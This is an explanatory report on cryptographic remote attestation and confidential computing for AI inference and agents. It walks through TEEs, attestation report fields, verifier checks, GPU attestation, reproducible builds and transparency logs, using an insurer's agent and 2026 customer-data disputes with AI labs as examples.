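# Cryptographic attestation as proof of data protection in AI, and whether it justifies autonomous agents in corporate networks

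## What is remote attestation, and why do companies want it for AI?

In remote attestation, a computer sends signed evidence of its hardware and software state to a distant party, who checks it before trusting the machine. A bank might use it to make sure that a rented server is running the bank's own program, unaltered, before sending that server any account data. The technique dates from the early 2000s. It has become a selling point in AI because companies now send contracts, medical files and source code to models on other companies' computers, and many want more than a promise about what happens there.

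### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption has long protected data at rest on a disk and data in transit across a network. A company can encrypt its database, and TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, encrypts a request on its way to a server. TLS protection ends at the server, where the request becomes data in use, held in working memory while a program processes it. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) explains that a prompt usually sits in memory in plaintext. The host operating system can read it there, as can the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical server among several virtual machines) and anyone with privileged access to the machine.

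To run a language model, the server splits the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications with the model's weights. Ordinary chips need the unencrypted values for this. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted numbers, but these need so much extra computation that commercial services normally decrypt the prompt first. The operator, which is the cloud company, AI supplier or other party running the machines, can therefore read every prompt, whether or not anyone there does.

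A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an encryption engine encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The plaintext still exists inside the processor, but fewer people and programs can access it.

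The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the operator's administrators. A TEE is meant to reduce it to the processor, its firmware and the code running inside the isolated part, but the processor's manufacturer remains part of it.

### How a machine can give evidence about itself

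Isolation alone does little for a remote customer, who cannot see whether the server has a TEE or what is running inside it. Without attestation, the customer would have to rely on the operator's claims. Attestation uses standard cryptography to provide evidence of both.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and for a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed that message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. In a certificate chain, the key in each certificate verifies the signature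 on the next, so a checker who trusts only the chip maker's master key can verify the key inside a particular chip.

Attestation combines these in a short exchange:

1. The hardware hashes the code and configuration that the machine has loaded. The resulting hash is the *measurement*.
2. The chip places the measurement in an *attestation report* and signs the report with a key that software cannot extract.
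3. A *verifier* checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with a *reference value*, the measurement it expects to see for approved software.
4. The *relying party*, such as the customer, acts on the verifier's result. It may send its data, or it may hand over a decryption key, a step that engineers call *key release*.

*Why is Attestation Required for Confidential Computing?*, by Alec Fernandez of Microsoft (2023), gives an example of key release. A company encrypts a server's disk and keeps the key in a separate key-management system. When the server powers on, it sends its evidence to that system. If the processor's firmware is an unacceptable version, the system withholds the key and the disk stays unreadable. Fernandez acknowledges that a customer's trust in the report depends on trusting the company that manufactured the hardware.

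"Attestation" also has a looser meaning that can mislead buyers. RAND defines it as technical assurances about relevant properties of a system, including a model's performance and fairness. Such an assurance may be a compliance document that involves no chip. Buyers should ask suppliers which kind of attestation they offer.

### From boot checks to confidential GPUs

Remote attestation took its modern form in 2003, when hardware and software companies formed the Trusted Computing Group and standardized the trusted platform module, a separate chip that records how a computer started up. Each stage of the startup hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip can sign the record so that a remote party can verify it. This was meant to catch malicious software that loads before the operating system and so evades programs running on top of it. Millions of business computers got the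 chip, but remote checking never became routine, largely because nobody built a way to distribute and maintain the correct hashes at scale. The module also did not hide a running program's data from the machine's owner.

Intel's SGX, which arrived in 2015, did attempt that by creating isolated regions, called enclaves, inside the main processor. Its early uses included copy protection on desktop computers, where a film studio wants to keep a key from the machine's owner. Enclaves were at first limited to 128 megabytes of memory, and programmers had to split their software into trusted and untrusted parts. In 2016, AMD instead encrypted the memory of whole virtual machines, and in 2020 both companies announced stronger designs along those lines, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Customers can run unmodified programs in these confidential virtual machines, which made the technology far easier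 to sell to cloud users. But large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and isolating the main processor doesn't protect a prompt once it moves to an unprotected GPU. Nvidia's H100, which shipped with a confidential mode in 2023, extended the isolation to the GPU.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation body that Google, Microsoft, Intel and others set up in 2019, added attestation to its definition of confidential computing at the end of 2022. According to Fernandez, many members had thought attestation was already implied. The consortium made it explicit because repeated data breaches had left customers skeptical of security assurances, and users wanted to see the evidence for themselves. Without attestation, a customer has to rely on the operator's word that a machine is isolated.

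### The claim

Aaron Fulkerson, chief executive of Opaque Systems, speaks of "cryptographic proof that data remains private throughout every AI workflow", which his company sells. According to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque raises $24M at $300M valuation for ‘confidential AI’ platform* (2026), Opaque, founded in 2021, runs customers' AI workloads inside enclaves, attaches attestation to them, and offers a development environment for building agents. Its investors include Intel Capital, whose parent company makes the underlying hardware. These commercial interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to read its wording closely.

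A signature proves only that the holder of a certain key signed certain bytes. Concluding that "data remains private" also requires premises about the chip that holds the key and about what the measured code does with the data. The claim that data remains private "throughout" a workflow requires still more. When Opaque announced its funding in February 2026, Fulkerson promised "runtime proof that data stayed private during computation", according to SiliconANGLE. But computation is only one part of a workflow, and data can leave the protected machine before the work is done.

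This gap is widest for AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, with little human approval between steps. A tool is any program the model can run, such as a database query or an email client. Some advocates of attestation go further than Fulkerson's privacy claim and argue that companies should keep autonomous agents off their networks until suppliers can provide such proof.

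### The customer-data disputes of 2026

Companies have been receptive to attestation suppliers this year, largely because of two disputes involving the two best-known American AI labs.

The first concerned storage. Many business customers had zero data retention, meaning the supplier does not keep prompts and outputs after it has answered. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ended that arrangement for its most capable class of model and began to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record will miss the pattern. Staff could read a conversation only if the company's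 systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer had asked in writing, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

Several large customers objected, as The Information first reported in September in *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) says that Nvidia confined Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work, while Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model on proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir pressed for a guarantee of zero retention that Anthropic could not later revoke. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, adds that a large American utility dropped a test on core power infrastructure when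 Anthropic refused it an irrevocable guarantee, but kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. These accounts rest partly on unnamed sources, and they document no case of Anthropic misusing a customer's data. The customers were reacting to what Anthropic would now be able to do, and to learning that it could change the terms.

The dispute at OpenAI was about whether its models had learned from customers' data. On September 8 the company published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been pursuing closely related results with the help of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster asked whether their private Codex material had played a part, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed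 by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI answered in its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work and that nobody had accessed specific user data. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

A day later the company went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, through training or otherwise, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*. The two statements can both be true, because the later one covers only two months of Buckmaster's prompts and the project had been running for most of a year. But OpenAI's customers cannot check either statement, which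 is uncomfortable for a company with trade secrets to protect. According to Reuters, both labs say they do not train on business customers' data by default, though both collect anonymized metadata to improve their products.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that consumers have also brought a proposed class action, alleging that workers at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

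Anthropic's remedy, announced on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), was an offer to keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse across a rolling window of traffic and send any warning to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. While they waited for the scheme, eligible customers got zero retention back on the models then covered. The scheme reached public beta in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's personnel nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. Customers who do not use the scheme remain under the standard retention policy, which also applies to the newer Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered models*.

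This resolves much of the concern about storage but changes little for data in use, because the model and the monitoring software still have to read the text, and the announcement offers customers no attestation of the machines on which they do so. Kerner explicitly connects the issue to confidential computing, and asks whether a vendor's promise not to look is enough or whether the customer needs proof that the vendor cannot. But that question comes from an article about the launch of an attested product, and many companies have addressed the same worry in other ways. Palantir wanted better contract terms, and Northrop Grumman, by 李's account, has long run open models on servers with no internet connection. The disputes are therefore good evidence that customers want assurances they can check or enforce, but weaker evidence that they want attestation in particular.

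### An insurer's agent

Consider an insurance company that wants an agent to handle demand letters. In a demand letter, an injured person's lawyer sets out what happened, what the treatment cost and how much money the client wants. The insurer rents a cloud machine to run the agent program, buys access to a model from an AI supplier, keeps its claims database in its own data center and uses an outside email provider. For each letter, the agent works through these steps:

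| Step | What the agent handles | Where the plaintext appears |
|---|---|---|
| Read the demand letter | The claimant's name, injuries and medical bills | The rented cloud machine |
| Look up the claim file | The policy, earlier payments, staff notes on the case | The claims database and the cloud machine |
| Call the model | The letter and extracts from the file, in one prompt | The AI supplier's processors and GPUs |
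| Update the record | A summary and a suggested settlement figure | The cloud machine and the claims database |
| Send an email | A reply to the lawyer or a note to a colleague | The cloud machine, the email provider and the recipient's computer |

The claimant's medical history can pass through machines run by several operators before the task is finished, and the opposing lawyer may be among the people who receive it at the end. The insurer wants to know that none of those operators can read or keep more than the job requires. It also has to consider the letter, which a stranger wrote and which goes straight to a program that can change records and send mail in the insurer's name.

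## What does an attestation report contain, and how is it checked?

An attestation report is a small file of hashes, version numbers and settings. AMD's is 1,184 bytes. None of its fields directly concerns privacy, so any conclusion about privacy depends on how someone checks them. The insurer would want a report from its rented cloud machine before sending it any medical bills, and reports from the AI supplier's machines, which receive the same bills in every prompt.

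### The parties

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, gives the parties in attestation common names in its Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines each role by what it produces and consumes.

| Role | What it produces | Who might fill it for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence, meaning the attestation report | The rented cloud machine |
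| Endorser | A signed statement that the hardware measures and signs correctly | AMD or Intel, through the certificate for the chip's key |
| Reference value provider | The measurements of approved software | Whoever builds the agent program |
| Verifier | A result, after checking the evidence | A program that the insurer runs, or a service it pays for |
| Relying party | A decision, such as releasing a key | The insurer's key-management system |

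One company can hold several of these roles. AMD can endorse its chips and supply the reference values for its own firmware, and the insurer may be both verifier and relying party.

The architecture separates the verifier's judgment from the relying party's because a machine can be healthy and still not be entitled to the data. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an office network whose owner wants to admit only the company's own laptops, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. The insurer has the same problem, because another customer of the same cloud could rent an identical machine and start the same agent program, and that machine's report would also match the reference values.

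Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back. The passport model saves work, but the result may be out of date by the time a relying party receives it.

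### How a measurement is built

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the kernel loads programs. To summarize the whole sequence in one value, the hardware folds each new hash into a running one. The trusted platform module keeps the running value in a platform configuration register, or PCR. Software cannot set a PCR directly, Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only send the chip a hash and ask it to extend the register, and the chip then computes

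`PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old || measurement)`

where the two bars mean that the chip joins the values end to end before hashing them. Here is a startup with made-up hashes of four digits (real ones typically have 64 or 96):

| Stage | Hash of the component | Register afterwards | Hash if someone alters the kernel | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0000 | – | 0000 |
| Firmware | 3a1f | 7c02 | 3a1f | 7c02 |
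| Kernel | b94e | e518 | 20c7 | 9ad3 |
| Agent program | 55d0 | 1f6b | 55d0 | 4e80 |

The agent program is the same file in both cases, with the same hash, 55d0. The final register value differs because the chip combined 55d0 with a different earlier value. Loading the same components in another order would also change the final value.

To bring the register back to 1f6b, an attacker who altered the kernel would need a further input that produces that value when hashed with the current one, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the one-way hash also prevents anyone from removing a measurement from the record. Each stage hashes the next before starting it, so the altered kernel's measurement is recorded before the kernel can run and try to interfere.

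This protection does not cover the first stage, because nothing ran earlier that could have measured it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust, and the verifier has to rely on the endorser to vouch for it.

Intel and AMD apply the same idea somewhat differently. A Linux kernel patch on the mailing-list archive Patchew (2025) describes five registers for each virtual machine under Intel TDX. One holds the measurement taken when the machine was built, and software can extend the other four at runtime, much like PCRs. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor loads the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory piece by piece, and the chip's firmware extends a running hash with each piece. The firmware finalizes the hash just before the machine starts, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025).

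How much software that value covers depends on the setup, and it is often less than a buyer would assume. In *SoK*, a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) explain that AMD's launch measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the virtual machine. It does not cover the operating system or the files on disk, which load later. If the insurer's reference value were of this kind, the insurer could not use a match to verify the agent program.

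Measured direct boot extends the launch measurement to cover the kernel, the initial disk image and the kernel's startup options. The host hashes all three and puts the hashes in a table inside the virtual firmware, which is included in the measurement. The firmware then hashes each component itself and compares the result with the table, so it would detect false hashes supplied by the host. The startup options can include a hash that covers the whole system disk, and Linux checks each block against it as it reads. If that hash is included, a change to the agent program changes the launch measurement.

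### The fields of a report

AMD's report has about 30 fields. These matter most to a checker:

| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 48 bytes | The hash of what the hypervisor loaded at launch |
| Security versions | 8 bytes each | Patch levels of the chip's firmware, now and at launch |
| Policy | 8 bytes | Settings the machine's owner chose, including whether debugging is allowed |
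| Report data | 64 bytes | Anything the virtual machine wants to include |
| Report ID | 32 bytes | An identifier that stays with this virtual machine for its lifetime |
| Chip ID | 64 bytes | An identifier for the processor, unless the host hides it |
| Signature | 512 bytes | A signature over everything before it |

In RATS terms, the whole report is evidence. *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), an IETF draft data format, describes the attester that produces the report as specialized hardware that runs only AMD-signed firmware.

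The security version has a separate number for each of several components, including the chip's bootloader, its microcode and the operating system of its security processor. AMD raises a component's number when it fixes a vulnerability. The signing key prevents a host with old firmware from passing as patched. The chip derives this key from its own secret and a security version, and it can derive keys only for versions up to the one it is running, so a chip on version 8 cannot sign as version 9.

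The debug flag is a single bit. According to Intel's documentation for its TDX attestation libraries, which describes an equivalent flag, the host's hypervisor can read the virtual machine's private memory and processor state in debug mode. Developers need this access to find faults, but Intel treats any machine with the flag set as untrusted. The flag has its own field outside the measurement, so a checker that compared only hashes would accept a machine running the approved software even if the operator could read its memory.

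Report data is the only field that the attested software fills in. The chip copies its 64 bytes into the report without interpreting them, and the signature covers them. They may hold a random number that the verifier sent, a public key, or a hash of longer data. A valid signature proves that the bytes came from the virtual machine that the rest of the report describes.

The host can also tell AMD's firmware not to use the chip's key. The firmware then produces a complete report with zeros in place of the signature, and the verifier has no reason to believe the report even if all its fields are accurate.

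Intel's equivalent document is called a quote. It includes the launch measurement, the four runtime registers and a measurement of the TDX module, which is the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines from the host. The virtual machine can produce only a local report, which can be checked only on the same computer. So an Intel-signed program called the quoting enclave, which runs outside the virtual machine, checks the local report and signs it for use elsewhere.

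### The checks, in order

Suppose that the insurer runs its own verifier. It sends the cloud machine a nonce, which is a random number that it has never used before, and asks for a report. When the report arrives, the verifier works through it:

1. It checks the signature, then follows the certificate chain to the manufacturer's root key. AMD's chain has two links above the key that signs the report. On an Intel machine the quoting enclave's key signs the quote, a key specific to the processor certifies the enclave's key, and Intel certifies the processor's.
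2. It downloads the manufacturer's revocation lists and rejects the report if any certificate in the chain appears there. Until the manufacturer revokes a stolen signing key, forged reports will pass this step.
3. It compares the security version with the manufacturer's current data on which versions have known vulnerabilities.
4. It compares the measurements with its reference values, which it must have obtained from somewhere it trusts.
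5. It looks in the report data for the nonce it sent.
6. It applies the remaining rules of its policy, for example that debugging must be off.

The signature has to come first, because anyone could have written the other fields of an unsigned report.

Some of these steps have more than two possible outcomes. Intel's verification library treats an invalid signature or a revoked certificate as a definite failure. It can also report that the firmware is out of date, that the hardware's configuration leaves it exposed, or that some vulnerability remains unless the customer's own software guards against it, and the caller must then decide whether to accept the result. For strict checking, Intel advises callers to accept only a result with no such qualification, and to supply a trusted current time so that the library can tell whether its revocation lists and version data have expired. Expired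 data does not by itself cause an error, but is reported in a separate value that a careless programmer might never read.

A cloud customer cannot patch the host's firmware, so a policy that rejects firmware with known vulnerabilities may leave the customer's own service down until the cloud operator installs a patch. A company can truthfully say it verifies attestation reports even if its policy accepts such firmware, so a buyer learns more by asking for the policy than by asking whether the company verifies reports.

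Customers can also have a service check the quote. According to Intel's documentation, one such service, Trust Authority, issues a signed token that lists which of the customer's policies the quote matched and the date of the platform's patch level. The Greek security company CENSUS tested attestation on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) and found that the customer must still verify the token's signature and compare its contents with the original quote. A customer who skips these checks is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS considered this a practical risk because it had found and reported a non-malicious bug in Intel's service during its tests.

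### One report that passes and two that fail

The insurer's verifier requires the measurement 1f6b from the startup above and a security version of 8 or higher. It receives three reports on different days, each with a valid signature and no revoked certificates.

| Check | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security version | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Measurement | 1f6b | 4e80 | 1f6b |
| Nonce sent | d27e | 61b8 | 0f93 |
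| Nonce in the report | d27e | 61b8 | d27e |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Off |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Monday's report passes every check. Tuesday's is genuine and fresh, but it contains 4e80, the measurement that the altered kernel produced. The verifier cannot tell from this value whether an attacker planted the kernel or an administrator installed a security update and forgot to send the insurer a new reference value. It rejects the report in either case, so ordinary updates can cause outages unless somebody keeps the list of reference values current. To find out which component changed, the insurer would need the machine's event log, which lists the individual hashes in the order the machine recorded them. The log needs no signature of its own, because the verifier can run the hashes through the formula again and check whether the result matches the signed value.

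An attacker who controls the host could save Monday's report, replace the software, and send the old report in answer to Wednesday's request. The signature would still be valid and the measurement correct, but the report would contain Monday's nonce instead of Wednesday's. The attacker cannot insert the new nonce without invalidating the signature, which covers that field.

Timestamps can also establish freshness, but many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the host, which they are not supposed to trust. RATS also allows a third party to periodically send out a new identifier, which all attesters include in their reports until the next one arrives. This suits large fleets because the verifier does not have to track a separate nonce for every machine, but an old report stays acceptable until the identifier changes.

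### Key release

Key release works for AI models as well as for the encrypted server disk in Fernandez's example. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an encrypted model on a device and sends the key once a protected environment on that device passes attestation, so that even the device's owner cannot read the model.

The disk key has to reach the attested virtual machine without the host reading it. To allow this, the virtual machine can generate a key pair in its protected memory and put the public key, or a hash of it, in the report data next to the nonce. The insurer's key-management system then encrypts the disk key to that public key, so only the machine described in the report can decrypt it. The report data can also tie a report to an encrypted connection.

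CENSUS compares two places to keep the disk key. An external key broker checks a report each time the machine starts, so the insurer can cut the machine off by configuring the broker to refuse the key. But if the broker is unreachable, the machine can't start its work, and a broker on a public network is itself a target. The alternative is to generate the key inside the virtual machine and seal it, which means encrypting it so that only the same machine in the same measured state can recover it. That works without a network connection, but the insurer can't revoke the key from outside, even after learning of a break-in. For claim files the broker seems the better choice, since an insurer that discovers a breach will want to stop the machine from opening those files again, although refusing the key has no effect on a running machine that already holds it.

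### Attesting the GPU

The attestation report described so far covers the main processor and the virtual machine on it. A GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has its own memory, firmware and signing key, and it produces a separate report. That report covers the firmware the GPU has loaded and settings fixed in the chip at the factory. Software in the virtual machine collects this report and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a signed token describing the GPU's configuration.

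The customer then holds two valid documents and needs to know whether they describe parts of the same machine. RATS has a general scheme for this, called the composite device. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, a large network router has several slots, each with its own evidence, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. That slot, the lead attester, collects the other slots' evidence and adds its own statement about how the slots fit together.

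Intel's Trust Authority offers a composite check of a confidential virtual machine and its GPU. When CENSUS tested Intel TDX with an H100 on early-access Google Cloud machines in April 2025, compatibility problems prevented the composite check from working, so the testers joined the two reports by hand. Their client sent the virtual machine a nonce. The virtual machine created a certificate for encrypted connections and placed the nonce and a hash of the certificate in its TDX quote. The client checked the quote, connected to the machine that held the certificate, and sent a query about the GPU over that connection. Software in the virtual machine confirmed that the GPU's confidential mode was on and its development mode was off, carried out the GPU attestation, and returned the token. The client checked the token, then uploaded its workload over the same connection.

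The join worked, but it relied on software in the virtual machine, which also chose the nonce for the GPU's report. Malicious software could have passed along a token from a genuine GPU in another computer. The client could therefore trust the GPU only if the processor's measurement covered the program that requested the GPU's report.

CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware running on the GPU but not the driver, the program in the virtual machine that loads this firmware and controls the GPU. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU through memory that the host can read, and the driver helps set up the keys. A malicious driver could tamper with that setup without leaving any sign in the GPU's report. Only the processor's report can cover the driver, through a measurement of the disk it comes from. If the processor's measurement stops at the virtual firmware,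 as Eisoldt and colleagues found it typically does on AMD, neither report covers the driver.

The compatibility failure may have been specific to that preview, and CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. The point about drivers applies to any cloud at any date, because it concerns what each of the two reports covers. A valid GPU token is only part of what an AI supplier's customers need. They also need the processor's report, the evidence that links the two, and a measurement that includes the driver.

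### The state at launch and the state later

A virtual machine can request a report from AMD's firmware at any time. The fresh nonce in the report proves that the chip signed it recently, but the measurement is still the one from launch. Suppose the insurer's agent starts on Monday and on Thursday opens a PDF that exploits a fault in its file reader, giving an attacker control of the program. Friday's report will contain the same hash as Monday's, 1f6b, because the attacker changed the program in memory and the firmware does not measure that memory again.

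Intel's runtime registers partly close this gap. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that the fourth is available for events after startup, so monitoring software can use it to record each program the machine launches. But a register holds only what software sends to it. If Thursday's attacker works inside a program that is already running, there may be no new launch to record, and the register would then stay the same. An attacker who takes over the monitoring software can stop it from recording anything further, but cannot erase what it has already recorded.

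Repeated attestation is still useful, mostly because the rest of the machine changes over time. Operators can update AMD's firmware while virtual machines keep running, and each report gives both the current version and the version at launch. Intel's library returns a separate result for a machine that started under an older, less secure TDX module and now runs under a patched one. Intel leaves the relying party to decide whether to replace secrets the machine held earlier. A later check also uses newer revocation lists and vulnerability data, so an unchanged machine that passed in March can fail in June. Because AMD's report ID stays with one virtual machine for its lifetime, the insurer can tell whether this is the machine it approved or a new copy.

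How often to check depends on what happens when a check fails. If the insurer has the cloud machine attest every hour and gives it credentials for the claims database that expire after an hour, a machine that fails loses its access within an hour. Birkholz and colleagues mention a stricter device, a watchdog timer in protected hardware that restarts a computer unless the timer keeps receiving fresh evidence that the computer is healthy.

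Restarting the machine is more useful against an attacker who broke in after launch than requesting another report. A restart clears the machine's memory and reloads the software from a disk that the new launch measurement covers. The attacker would then have to break in again, unless the malicious code was stored on a part of the disk that the measurement left out.

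## How does a customer learn what the attested code does?

A measurement shows which code a machine loaded but not what that code does. Suppose the AI supplier's server program copies every prompt into a debugging file that the supplier's engineers can open. The chip hashes this program like any other. The measurement matches the reference value because the supplier provided that value, so the insurer's verifier accepts the machine.

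*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation can show a program is authentic and unaltered, but cannot detect a vulnerability or a backdoor in it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 introduction to its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, warned that a new version of a cloud service may add routine logging that inadvertently captures sensitive data, and that outside researchers would have no way to detect it. Customers must rely on someone else's account of the code unless they build all the software themselves and run it on hardware they can review.

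The insurer can build its own agent program but not the AI supplier's server software. For that software, it needs a reference value and some reason to believe that the code the value identifies treats prompts properly.

### The supply of reference values

A complete set of reference values has to come from several companies, because it covers the processor's firmware, the kernel, the GPU's firmware and driver, and the application. CoRIM, the IETF's draft format for publishing reference values, had matured by the end of 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, but few vendors were publishing measurements in it or in any other form.

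Nvidia does publish the expected measurements for its GPUs, and Meta uses them in Private Processing, the system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that Meta downloads the measurements in advance and passes them to each virtual machine as it starts. The virtual machine compares them with the GPU's report and shuts down if they differ. For some of the firmware, Meta accepts only the versions it uses, so a GPU running another genuine Nvidia version fails the check.

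Most companies have not got this far. In 2025 the market research firm IDC surveyed more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries, and 84% named attestation validation as their top difficulty in adopting confidential computing, according to Unmitigated Risk. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites the same survey's finding that 75% of organizations are adopting the technology. Only 18% had it in production, and the other 57% were piloting or testing it. Neither source names who paid for the survey, so it may have had a sponsor with an interest in high adoption figures.

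### From source code to measurement

If the supplier publishes its source code, anyone can read what the program does with a prompt. But the chip measures the binary, the file of machine instructions compiled from the source. A supplier could publish harmless source code and run a binary built from different code.

The obvious test is to compile the published code and compare hashes. With ordinary tools this often fails even when the supplier is honest, because a compiler may write the time of the build or the names of local folders into the binary. A *reproducible build* removes such differences, so that everyone who compiles the same source gets the same binary, bit for bit. The check then works like this:

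1. The supplier publishes the source code with a provenance statement, which lists the compiler, commands and settings that it used.
2. A reviewer reads the source code and compiles it on a computer that the reviewer controls.
3. The reviewer hashes the resulting binary and publishes the hash.
4. The customer looks for that hash among the measurements from the attested machine.

If a reviewer's build of the insurer's agent program hashes to 55d0, and the cloud machine's event log also contains 55d0, the machine loaded the code that the reviewer read. But a compromised compiler can insert instructions that appear nowhere in the source, so reviewers also need grounds to trust the compiler. Reviewers can also miss vulnerabilities. Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the most serious of the past fifteen years, were in open-source software with large communities.

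Hardware companies differ in how much they help customers understand their code. Intel publishes the source of its TDX module with extensive documentation and reproducible builds. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework*, AMD had published the source of its SEV firmware by 2024, but without even basic documentation.

Making a large program reproducible can take a lot of work, so some projects instead use a *trusted builder*, a separate service that compiles the source and signs a statement of which source produced which binary. Google's open-source project Oak runs one on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. To fake a statement, Google would need to compromise a competitor's service or get the competitor's help. Reviewers who rely on the builder don't have to compile the code themselves, but they have to trust whoever runs the builder.

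### Transparency logs

Even if the public code is good, a supplier, or an intruder in its systems, could build a special version for the insurer alone and send the insurer a matching reference value. A *transparency log*, which is a public, append-only list of software releases, makes this hard to hide. The customer's software refuses to connect to any machine whose measurement is missing from the log, so the special version would have to be listed there publicly.

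Downloading the whole list for every connection would be slow, so many logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes the entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. The operator signs that last hash, the tree head. Take a log with eight releases, whose hashes are h1 to h8. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator sends the customer three values: h4, h12 (the hash of the first pair) and h5678 (the hash of the last four). The customer already has h3 and computes:

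`h34 = Hash(h3 || h4)`

`h1234 = Hash(h12 || h34)`

`head = Hash(h1234 || h5678)`

If the result equals the signed tree head, release 3 is in the log. The number of values needed for this check grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a log with a million releases takes about 20.

A dishonest operator could still show the insurer one list and everyone else another. Independent monitors compare the tree heads they receive to catch this. An attacker could also delay updates for some internet addresses, so a few customers keep getting an old release with a known flaw. Monitors may notice odd release patterns, but the log does not prevent such delays.

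A log entry shows only that other people can find the release. Somebody still has to examine it, and if the log contains only hashes, outsiders can count the releases but cannot tell what any of them does.

### When the code is secret

AI suppliers often treat their server software as a trade secret, in which case the customer must trust an auditor. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* describes how to tie the auditor's findings to the running machine. The supplier gives the auditor the source code and the provenance statement in confidence. The auditor reviews the code, compiles it independently, and signs a certificate containing the findings and the hash of the binary. The certificate goes into a transparency log. When the customer receives an attestation report, it looks for a certificate with the same hash.

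The insurer never sees the code, so it relies on the auditor's skill and honesty, and the supplier often pays the auditor. But the hash shows whether the audited software is the software in use, which ordinary audit reports do not establish. For example, the audit Amazon published of Nitro, its system for isolating virtual machines, gave no technical guarantee that the designs reviewed matched those in production.

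A certificate can be valid even if the auditor reviewed only one component or found flaws that the supplier never fixed, so the insurer has to read the findings as well as match the hash.

Updates cause the most trouble, because a certificate covers only the release whose hash it contains. If the supplier discovers a serious vulnerability, it must either install a patch that no auditor has seen or leave the flawed version running during the review. As a compromise, the supplier can release the patch with a signed promise that a certificate will follow by a given date. Customers then accept unaudited code for a while, but they can hold the supplier to the date. The supplier can withdraw a flawed release by adding it to a revocation list, or by issuing short-lived approvals and not renewing them.

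*Property attestation* goes further by replacing the list of hashes in the customer's policy with a property, such as "writes no prompts to disk". The policy accepts any hash if a trusted certifier has vouched that the code behind it has that property. A routine kernel update like the one that may have caused Tuesday's failure at the insurer would pass if the certifier had approved it. The chip still measures only a hash, so the certifier has to establish the property by reading or testing the code. If the certifier wrongly approves some code, the customer's policy will accept it too.

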